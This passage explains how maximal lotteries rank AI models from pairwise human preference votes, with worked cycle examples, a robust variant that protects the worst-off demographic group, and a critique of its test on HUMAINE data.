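A maximal lottery handles a cycle by giving each system a probability instead of a rank. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, this avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily. The calculation starts from the margin for each pair,

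$$M_{ij}=\frac{\text{votes for }i-\text{votes for }j}{\text{votes for }i+\text{votes for }j}.$$

The lottery then assigns each system $i$ a probability $p_i$ so that $\sum_i p_iM_{ij}\ge0$ for every system $j$. A system drawn from the lottery therefore wins at least half the votes on average against any fixed opponent.

In a cycle of three, each system's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in the example are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A, so A gets 25%, B gets 50% and C gets 25%. The lottery wins $0.25\times30\%+0.50\times60\%+0.25\times50\%=50\%$ of votes against C, counting C against itself as an even split. It also wins 50% against A and against B. B gets the highest probability, even though C has more wins, because B is the only system that beats C.

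A service could use these probabilities to assign users to systems at random. A researcher could instead treat every system with a positive probability as part of the top tier. A system that beats every other in majority votes gets a probability of 100%. Adding an exact copy of a system only splits its probability between the two, so a company gains nothing by entering several identical versions.

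A drawback of maximal lotteries is that a tiny change in the votes can greatly change the probabilities. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with two language groups and three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, and both to model 3, by 80 to 20 in each comparison. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20, which creates a cycle. If English speakers make up 51% of the population, the lottery gives model 1 a probability of 100%. If they make up 49%, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%. An error of two percentage points in the population weights would therefore move about half of the probability.

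### Protecting the worst-off group

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest win rate that could occur if the groups' shares changed by up to a chosen amount. If any shares are possible, the lottery maximises its lowest win rate in any single group. In the language example, it picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third, so its win rate is at least 40% in both groups against any opponent. Choosing model 1 alone would guarantee 50% among English speakers, but only 20% among Spanish speakers, who prefer model 3.

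Choosing between census weights and a robust lottery is a value judgment that statistics can't settle. Census weights give every person equal influence, so a group with 5% of the population has little influence overall. A robust lottery protects such a group more, but makes the outcome somewhat worse for everyone else.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 15 models from HUMAINE, using four ethnic groups and, separately, four political groups. They calculated lotteries from 80% of the votes and checked them on the rest. As they allowed larger changes in the groups' shares, the win rate rose for the worst-off groups and fell slightly for the best-off ones.

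The smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes for 105 pairs of models, or about 13 per pair, so many apparent differences between groups could be chance. The votes probably include several answers from each comparison, because Khalaf and colleagues count 174,000 votes, while a later version of the dataset with more models had only 50,769 comparisons with an overall winner. If they split the votes at random, answers about the same conversation may have ended up in both parts, which would make the check less independent. They also didn't group the votes by age, the trait with the largest rank shifts in HUMAINE.
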